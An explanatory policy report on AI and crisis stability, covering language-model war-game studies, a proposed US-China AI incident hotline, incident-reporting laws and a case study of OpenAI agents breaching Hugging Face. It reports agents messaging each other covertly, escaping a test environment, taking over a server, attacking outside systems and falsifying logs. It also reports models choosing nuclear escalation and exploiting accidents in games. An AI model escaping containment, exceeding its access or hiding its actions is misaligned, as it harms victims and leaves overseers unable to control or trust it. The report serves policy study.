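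Payne also built accidents into the games. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only that player was told that the change was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games, and accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. (Jacobs wrongly reports the 86% as the models' own choices.) Some players tried to profit from their accidents, including Gemini, which planned to use the reputation for recklessness it had gained from one to secure its territorial gains. A government whose AI system causes an accident might make the same calculation and keep quiet, which is a problem for any measure that depends on the government disclosing it.

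*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models without an opponent or territorial rewards. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They gave these to eight models as multiple-choice questions and varied which country was acting. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Each model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

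The gap between 2% and Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions on average (two players and nearly 16 turns). If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one nuclear strike would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

The rules, deadlines, accidents and pressure from an opponent probably account for much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Different models can't explain all of it, since GPT-5.2 took part in both and used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games against itself and the other players in Payne's study.

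For an officer who wants advice, the models' inconsistency is more worrying than their averages, and an officer who asks only once, in one language, would not notice it. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. When the researchers added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. A frightened crew like that of the Vincennes would probably use similarly alarming language. Models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. The language of the prompt can matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear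 Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

### What games without real stakes can show

Zhao suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do. Neither models nor human players risk anything in a war game, but the humans have lives and countries that a real war would threaten.

These experiments therefore can't give the probability that a model would help to start a war. They also leave out the step that matters most for over-reliance, in which a model advises a commander who then makes the decision. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) says that showing that models behave like states or human leaders is not its primary aim. Even the source of the escalation is unknown, according to *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), in which AI players acted for two nuclear-armed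 nations in a border dispute.

The games are better at exposing failures. A model that recommends restraint on one run and a nuclear threat on the next is an unreliable adviser. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that war games can stress-test models but cannot show that a model is safe for consequential use. Matlin also warns about games in which language models referee as well as play, because the models' wording then determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Rivera and colleagues' experiment partly had this problem because GPT-3.5 wrote the account of each turn's consequences that the players read.

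### Fabricated content is believed during a crisis

Suppose a fake recording of a president ordering mobilisation appears online while two armies face each other across a border. The other side has to decide within hours whether to mobilise as well, so the forgery only needs to be believed until then. Shoker and colleagues describe two versions that would be harder to dismiss: an interactive fake that can hold a conversation in someone else's voice, and a series of fakes released between real events so that together they form a believable false history. Fakes also do damage when nobody believes them, because a government used to forgeries may ignore a genuine warning or apology.

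People can clearly make and spread fake material of this kind. In March 2022, for example, a fake video showed Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling his soldiers to surrender. It is much less clear that a government would go to war over a fake, because governments can check it against satellite images, intercepts and embassy reports. A fake mobilisation order would look odd if no troops moved. The risk is probably highest when there is no time to check, or when a fake angers the public so much that leaders feel unable to wait.

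### A state misjudges a rival's AI and acts early

Fearon's 1995 article gives another reason for war besides private information. A state that expects its rival to become much stronger can't rely on the rival's promise not to exploit that strength, so it may prefer to fight while it still can. In a simplified version, two states dispute something worth 1, and a later settlement will give each a share equal to its chance of winning a war at that point. A state is tempted to fight now if

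p(now) − c > p(later),

where p is its chance of winning and c is the cost of the war. Say that its chance is 0.6 today and the cost is 0.2, so fighting now is worth 0.4. If the rival's AI will really reduce its chance to 0.5, it should wait. If it wrongly believes that the figure will be 0.3, it has a reason to attack.

Foundation models make a state's future military strength unusually hard to estimate, since even their developers can be unsure what a model can do. Shoker and colleagues mention that machine learning might improve sensors so much that submarines could no longer hide, and some countries depend on submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that believed, even mistakenly, that its rival was close to this might put its forces on alert or consider striking first.

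There is little direct evidence for this pathway. In one of Rivera and colleagues' games, GPT-3.5 launched a full nuclear attack on a nation that had just acquired nuclear weapons, to remove the threat. In all of Payne's games about a rising and a declining power, models argued for acting before the balance shifted. But the scenario they were given included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, so they were partly repeating their instructions. The feared capability was not AI in either study.

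### Matching measures to pathways

Most of the workshop's measures are relevant to at least one of these pathways. To address over-reliance, Shoker and colleagues propose that the system cards of models used in defence also cover the risks of human-machine interaction. Their list is least useful against misjudged capability, because it has no measure for observation or verification.

| Pathway | Measure | How it would help |
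|---|---|---|
| An agent's intrusion looks like a state attack | Crisis hotline, incident sharing | The government of the country where the agent ran can explain quickly, and earlier reports make its explanation easier to believe |
| Officers trust a model's advice too much | System cards that cover over-reliance, table-top exercises, shared evaluations | Officers learn where the model fails before they need it |
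| Fabricated content is believed | Provenance marks and watermarks, crisis hotline | The recipient can check the source or ask the supposed speaker |
| A state misjudges a rival's AI | System cards backed by joint red teaming | The rival can base its estimate on tests it took part in |

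## Can a crisis hotline work for AI incidents?

The American and Chinese statements of September 2026 each devoted one sentence to the new channel for AI incidents. Such a hotline could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but a message alone is not proof. The record of earlier hotlines suggests that the channel will help only if each government finds out quickly what its companies' systems have done and can support its account with evidence.

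### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to start them. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

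Under Donald Trump, the subject returned as part of the trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for an incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reports that Bessent led the AI talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. By 21 September, Bessent was talking about an emergency hotline and a common view of dangers such as runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials announced the plan before the two leaders met.

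The two governments then published separate accounts of the summit. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. Quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the accounts match closely on the channel. Both promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, and neither defines an incident. The accounts differ on the dialogue. The White House wrote that the two countries had established one, which would meet again "by" November, while the Chinese ministry wrote that they had agreed to establish one, which would meet "in" November.

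The Americans also called it a dialogue on "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that China had agreed to the term. China's foreign ministry kept "AI" in its own text and said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference in wording probably matters little as long as the Americans mean AI in general. It would matter if a Chinese official thought an "SI incident" had to involve a machine smarter than people, and decided that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent did not count.

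China's foreign ministry added that the Chinese and US militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that such working-level arrangements looked like an effort to make stable relations more durable. The ministry listed the memorandum separately from the AI channel, so the two countries may soon have separate lines for military crises and AI.

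In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The news agency Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) quotes him as saying that the channel would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents with its own models. This description covers a country whose model has escaped, but not obviously a victim who wants to ask what is going on. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not tell his audience whether the channel was working yet.

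Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks, but Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper, mentions no decision about the channel. According to Bessent, the two leaders also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement recorded this.

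The two governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN, but it is unclear whether they held it. Trump and Xi could return to the subject at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December, however, he told journalists only that China would be represented in some way, according to myportal.gr's *Τραμπ*.

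### What the two governments have left open

Specialists disagree about what should trigger a message. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an incident means a stolen model, a break-in using AI, or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

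These answers would produce very different channels. The Australian government says that an OpenAI agent breached one of its health data portals. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have applied at once, whereas Chan's would have depended on the damage. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would have the channel cover deliberate attacks that use AI as well as accidents and unexpected behaviour during research. A government will not give notice of its own attacks, so in practice the attacks reported would be those by others, such as criminals using an American model against Chinese banks. Bessent has similarly suggested that future talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

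A low threshold for using the hotline seems better at first. It would produce many dull messages, but the channel would not sit idle as the 1963 line between Washington and Moscow did in its first years. However, each country would learn from frequent notices how often its rival's companies lose control of their systems, and the companies might resist that.

Response times are also undecided. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian says the two sides should agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one of them fails to report. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, so its views may resemble the government's. A person connected with the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two governments planned to discuss the details in November.

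Any deadline would depend on how fast companies investigate. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, the White House could not have explained the attack for about a week.

Triolo thinks a hotline would need dedicated technical staff to answer it, perhaps in the countries' existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Trade officials currently lead the dialogue. China's commerce ministry placed the September talks under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

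An advantage of that arrangement is that Bessent and He meet often and their superiors listen to them. But trade officials can't interpret an agent's activity records, and a trade dispute could shut down the channel. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

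Triolo also points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, the officials running the hotline would have nothing to pass on.

### Two calls that China did not take

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The fighter's pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the authorities detained its crew of 24. American officials telephoned their Chinese counterparts and for hours got no answer, even though a direct line between the two presidents had existed since 1998. The usual American explanation is that Chinese officials would not speak before their leaders had settled on a position. Those leaders also had to learn from their own military what had happened. In Beijing's view,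 the American plane had caused the collision and Washington owed an apology.

In February 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, and an American fighter shot it down off the east coast. Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but the Chinese military refused. China's defense ministry said the United States had spoiled the atmosphere for a conversation by shooting down what Beijing called a civilian airship.

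Shoker and colleagues report two other explanations from researchers. One is that the Chinese military regards transparency and confidence-building measures as "disadvantageous", because they make increasingly brazen behaviour seem normal. On this view, a hotline mainly makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China, and Chinese commanders would rather discourage those operations. The other is that American officers are supposed to prevent escalation, while Chinese officers have a stronger incentive to avoid blame for a mistake, and none of them wants to bring the message to his superiors.

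Better procedures could help if the problem is fear of blame, because a duty officer whose job is to log incoming notices takes little personal risk by logging one. They won't persuade commanders who object to the measures themselves. AI might still be an easier subject than surveillance flights, because China gains much less from American fear of stray agents. Chinese companies build agents too, and one of them could cause the next accident.

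Chinese military opinion is also more varied than the two missed calls suggest. The US and Chinese armed forces held the fourth meeting of their working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and they held their annual maritime safety talks in Shanghai later that month. According to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026), the Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping argued after the Shanghai meeting that the two sides should regularly refine their rules and strengthen communication. These talks took place while relations were warm, but China had suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

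The Chinese balloon is probably the best historical parallel to a stray AI agent. A government said a civilian system had strayed abroad by accident, and the country it entered did not believe this. Some American officials later thought winds had blown the balloon off course, though they still considered it a surveillance device. China's explanation may therefore have been partly true, but it reassured no one because Beijing offered little to support it and China's military would not discuss the matter.

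### The cyber line between Washington and Moscow

The cyber line that the United States and Russia set up in June 2013 has three levels. Their computer emergency teams agreed to exchange technical data about malicious software. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already handled missile notices, took on formal messages about cyber incidents. A telephone line connected the White House's cybersecurity coordinator to a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

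On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the White House sent Moscow a warning through the risk reduction centers. The White House said it had detected malicious activity from servers in Russia against American election systems, and that interference would be unacceptable. American officials later told reporters that Russia acknowledged the message the next day and sent a denial after the election.

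The equipment worked, and Barack Obama was able to state a red line in private. Shoker and colleagues cite a CBS report on the Russian hacking to show how a hotline can clarify red lines. But the exchange did not help settle who was responsible. US intelligence agencies had already blamed the Russian government for the hacking, and a denial without evidence gave them no reason to reconsider. Nobody outside the Russian government can say whether the warning restrained it in the last week of the election campaign.

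The three levels would suit AI incidents well. Technicians could compare records of what an agent did, duty officers could send notices of ordinary incidents, and senior officials could talk when an agent reached something as sensitive as a missile-warning network. In 2016, however, the victim was writing to a government it believed guilty. Bessent's channel is meant for a government that wants to explain its own accident, which works only if the victim can tell whether the explanation is honest. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, finds it unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

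### When should an explanation reassure?

Suppose that a Chinese ministry finds an intruder on its network and traces it to servers in the United States. Beijing puts the probability that Washington ordered the intrusion at 30%. The alternative is that an American company's agent escaped during a test. Washington then sends a message denying an attack and explaining that the intrusion was an accident. Say that it would send this message in 90% of real accidents, and that it would also send it, as a lie, in 60% of deliberate attacks. By Bayes's rule, the probability of an attack after the message is

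(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.81 ≈ 22%.

The message has helped, but Beijing still sees more than a one in five chance that it is under attack.

Now suppose that Washington also sends the company's logs, which are timed records of the agent's commands. The ministry can compare them with the traces on its own machines. If Washington could supply such logs in 90% of accidents, but only 5% of attackers could produce convincing ones, the probability becomes

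(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.015 / 0.645 ≈ 2%.

These figures assume that Washington knows about nearly every accident. If companies tell it about only half of them, it can explain only 45%, since it can't describe an accident that it has never heard of. A government that ordered an attack knows all about it, so it can still send its lie in 60% of cases. The bare message now gives

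0.18 / (0.18 + 0.7 × 0.45) = 0.18 / 0.495 ≈ 36%.

Washington's message has made Beijing more suspicious. An explanation reassures only when an innocent government is more likely to send one than a guilty government, and poor reporting by companies can make the guilty government the more likely sender. Poor reporting also changes what silence means, as the last row of the table shows.

| What Beijing receives, starting from 30% | Companies report every accident | Companies report half |
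|---|---|---|
| An explanation without evidence | 22% | 36% |
| An explanation with logs | 2% | 5% |
| No explanation | 63% | 24% |

Nobody knows the true percentages, and the starting figure depends heavily on politics. In a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing's suspicion might start at 80%. With full reporting, an explanation alone would lower it only to 73%, and even good logs would leave it at 18%. Logs still reduce suspicion far more than an explanation does in every version of the example.

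Logs shared over a hotline have to be trustworthy. Reuters reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. An honest government could therefore pass on false records without knowing it. The logs would need to come from systems that the agent could not alter, and both sides would have to agree on that before an incident. Logs can also reveal a company's methods and security flaws. Triolo expects the channel to last only if the two sides can protect such sensitive information.

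A warning would be even better if it arrived before the victim noticed anything. Very few attackers would send one that early, because a spy has little reason to draw attention to an undiscovered intrusion, although one might admit to a small intrusion to distract from a larger one. Bessent described a channel in which each country reports on its own models, which fits this use well. A company would have to notice the escape before the victim did, which OpenAI did not manage in July.

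### If a rival ignores the line, lies on it or leans on it

Given China's record, some calls will probably go unanswered. Written notices reduce this problem because they can inform a recipient who does not want to talk. A Chinese duty officer could read an American message, and technicians could check the attached logs, without a general having to answer the phone. Notices would help less when the victim of an incident has questions, since no procedure can make an unwilling government explain itself.

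Regular use would help here too. If the Chinese side normally acknowledged test messages within an hour, Washington could at least learn something from an unexplained silence during an incident. In 2001 and 2023, American officials had no such pattern to compare the silence with.

Shoker and colleagues suggest that, in addition to procedures, a hotline may need parties who share a view of the risks and believe that such measures reduce escalation. Washington and Beijing do not yet have that shared understanding, and the talks could do more to build it than the hotline itself. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the most realistic goal is to begin discussing how each country sees the risks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship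 allows, but he accepts that talking could help both governments understand the dangers.

A hotline can be useful even if governments sometimes lie on it. In the example, an explanation alone still had some value, although a guilty government would lie 60% of the time. A government caught lying would also find it harder to convince its rival after a genuine accident. That risk may not deter a government planning one decisive attack, but it should discourage lies about lesser intrusions, which are far more common.

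A third country could cause worse trouble. Shoker and colleagues warn that with three major military powers, one might try to exploit crisis communication between the other two. For example, a third state's hackers could break into a Chinese ministry through rented American servers and leave traces like those of a stray AI agent. Washington would have no accident to explain and no company logs to send, so its honest denial would look like a lie. Technicians on both sides would then have to examine the servers together, which requires a working relationship built before the crisis.

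Leaders may also treat the hotline as a substitute for making companies contain their agents. The law scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would reduce the number of accidents, whereas a hotline can only help to explain them.

A ministry whose network has been breached should not wait for an explanation before defending it, because the intruder could keep moving through the network in the meantime. Its staff can disconnect machines and block traffic at once without harming the other country. Only retaliation should wait for the explanation, and by then the ministry will have had time to preserve its own evidence.

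The harder problem is that the channel changes what each side expects. Once Washington has promised to report serious accidents, Beijing may read silence as proof of an attack. In the example, that would be a fair inference if companies told their government about every accident, since silence would raise the probability of an attack to 63%. If they reported only half of their accidents, it would be a mistake, because silence would lower the probability slightly, to 24%. Each government therefore needs to know how well reporting works in the other country as well as its own. Until the reporting rules exist, Washington and Beijing should tell each other that silence may mean a government does not know whether an accident has happened.

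## What should developers and governments tell one another about incidents?

Governments depend on companies to tell them about AI accidents, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require such reports. The deadlines in these laws start only when a developer discovers an incident, so they would not have shortened the nine days OpenAI needed to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. The American laws may not have covered the attack, since it injured nobody.

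### Warning, attribution and learning

Companies and governments share information about incidents to warn others, establish who was responsible, and prevent similar incidents. If an AI agent has stolen a hospital's passwords, the hospital needs to know within hours which ones were taken, but it can wait to learn why. A government that finds an agent in its network wants to know whose agent it is and whether an official sent it. Other developers want to know which safeguards failed, and for them a month's delay is worthwhile if it makes the account more accurate.

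| Purpose | Who needs the information | How soon | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Anyone the agent may have reached, and the technicians who help them | Hours | Stolen passwords, server addresses, signs of an intrusion |
| Attribution | The victim and its government | Hours to days | Evidence of whose system it was and what its operators had told it to do |
| Learning | Other developers, regulators, researchers | Weeks to months | Causes, failed safeguards, earlier near misses |

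In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates three activities: ongoing voluntary sharing, formal reports to an authority after a particular event, and the work of containing an incident. It argues that companies will share less if a voluntary disclosure can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members would benefit from narrow reporting duties, but the argument is plausible. The scheme doesn't treat helping governments establish with one another who caused an incident as a separate purpose, though this purpose matters most for avoiding a conflict.

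### Deadlines for developers and victims

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets the deadline in days, and also sets one for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. Developers can follow the Code or demonstrate compliance with the Act another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or the serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's draft guidance (2025).

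A developer's initial report under the Code covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the response. The developer can leave gaps if it points them out, and can add an analysis of the causes later. It updates the report at least every four weeks and submits a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

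- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

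New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same definitions but a shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or have enough facts to reasonably believe so. The governor signed the amended law in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley.

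Both state laws apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to have done so, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). Others may have passed the threshold without announcing it.

Victims of cyber incidents often have much less time to report them. Under a separate EU directive on network security, important organisations must send their national response team a first notice within 24 hours, a second within 72 hours and a final report within a month (Cullen International, *All you need to know about the new NIS2 Directive*, 2022). Since November 2025, China's internet regulator has required network operators to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour if they affect critical infrastructure, and within four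 hours in most other cases. The Chinese rules mainly apply to the organisation whose network was hit, not to the developer of a model that caused the damage.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Developer | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Developer | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Developer | Death | 10 days |
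| EU Code | Developer | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| EU network security directive | Victim | Significant security breach | 24 hours for the first notice |
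| China's cybersecurity rules | Victim | More serious cybersecurity incidents | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |

The US officials who run the channel to Beijing could be the last to learn of an incident. If a Chinese power company found an American AI agent in its network, the Chinese government could know within an hour. The developer might have days to tell California, even if it already knew what had happened. California may then pass the report to the federal government, but it doesn't have to, and New York's office has similar discretion.

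The UK government's *Incident reporting* describes how help from the national cyber security centre was delayed because British organisations had 72 hours to notify their regulator, which only then told the centre. Developers could avoid this delay by sending the first notice to a national response team and the regulator at the same time.

### The companies' own agreement

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share safety information with one another. The six companies taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and "capabilities of concern", which include the ability to help with biological weapons and to act autonomously. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve a test or detect an attack.

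The agreement is voluntary and isn't primarily a system for reporting accidents. A company could tell the others about an agent's escape because it reveals a worrying capability, but it has no deadline for doing so. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, lists security flaws and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) among the things companies have shared. The Forum's own assessment is that the exchange has led to concrete improvements in safety.

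The group is also small and includes neither Hugging Face nor any Chinese developer. The Forum wants to add more companies and is considering sharing information with governments, which would make the agreement more useful for warning.

### Nine days in July

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented test of these arrangements. OpenAI dates the events as follows in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
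|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and staff on duty let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
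| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI investigates an alert about agents in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it knew that an autonomous agent was involved but not whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies were in contact three days before either knew they were investigating the same incident.

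The two companies made the connection by comparing technical traces. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Neither company could have been sure of the connection without the other's evidence.

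Two governments could compare evidence of an intrusion without revealing much by exchanging hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. If both had the same stolen password, the hashes would match, but neither could feasibly work out a long random password from its hash. A match would show that both sides were looking at the same intrusion, but not whether an official had ordered it.

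Independent evidence about the dates is limited. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the earlier warnings and the moment when OpenAI learned of its agents' role. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to check its main findings. This gives the public some reassurance, but a rival government would probably want evidence from someone OpenAI did not choose and pay.

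### Would the rules have helped?

The EU Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches would probably have applied, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, was also involved. This is uncertain because a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage. The Commission's enforcement powers were not due to begin until 2 August, two weeks after the discovery.

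It is much less clear that OpenAI had to report the attack to California. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. The agents reportedly falsified logs, and the evaluation was designed to test their hacking rather than their honesty. But a lawyer could dispute whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts such reports from its public records law.

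Suppose all three sets of rules had been in force and had covered the attack. The latest date for a first report would have been

start of the attack + time to discover the developer's role + legal deadline.

OpenAI took nine days to discover its role, so New York's deadline would have fallen on day 12 (23 July), the EU's on day 14 (25 July) and California's on day 24 (4 August). OpenAI told the public on day 10, sooner than any of these rules would have required it to act. Even a requirement to report immediately on discovery would not have shortened the nine days before OpenAI knew.

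Better monitoring would have saved more time than a stricter deadline. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response. One OpenAI team had noticed the agents' message board in May, but OpenAI writes that its significance was not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response.

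### What a foreign government would have seen

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asks readers to imagine that the agents had come from a Chinese company. "This would be an international crisis," he writes. He may be overstating it, since intrusions rarely lead to the use of force. But between 16 and 20 July, the American government would have known that an autonomous agent had attacked an American company, and the Chinese developer could not have explained why.

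The eventual explanation would also have been hard to believe. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said on the day of OpenAI's announcement that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but OpenAI was another American company and a Hugging Face customer. An official in Washington who heard the same explanation from Beijing after nine days might suspect that someone had invented it in that time.

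The breach of the Australian health data portal that VOA mentions is closer to the kind of incident confidence-building measures are meant for, because the victim was a government. But Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect that Washington had ordered the breach.

A rival that knows how long companies usually take to trace an incident is less likely to take a week's silence as a sign of guilt. Regulators could help by publishing typical detection times. California's emergency office must publish anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Its first report is due on 1 January 2027 and could include the median time between an incident and its discovery. If the median were nine days, Beijing would have reason to wait at least that long before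 drawing conclusions, although waiting is much harder during a military crisis.

### Near misses and the aviation model

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

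In response, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has been running since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others confidentially report mistakes and close calls. NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, runs the system and removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalize pilots who unintentionally break a rule and report it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

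OpenAI's warnings between May and early July were near misses of this kind. If other developers had heard in early July that agents were using a shared server to get out of a test environment, they could have checked their own servers. OpenAI told the maker of the server software about one flaw on 6 July, which was useful, but the agents soon found another way out.

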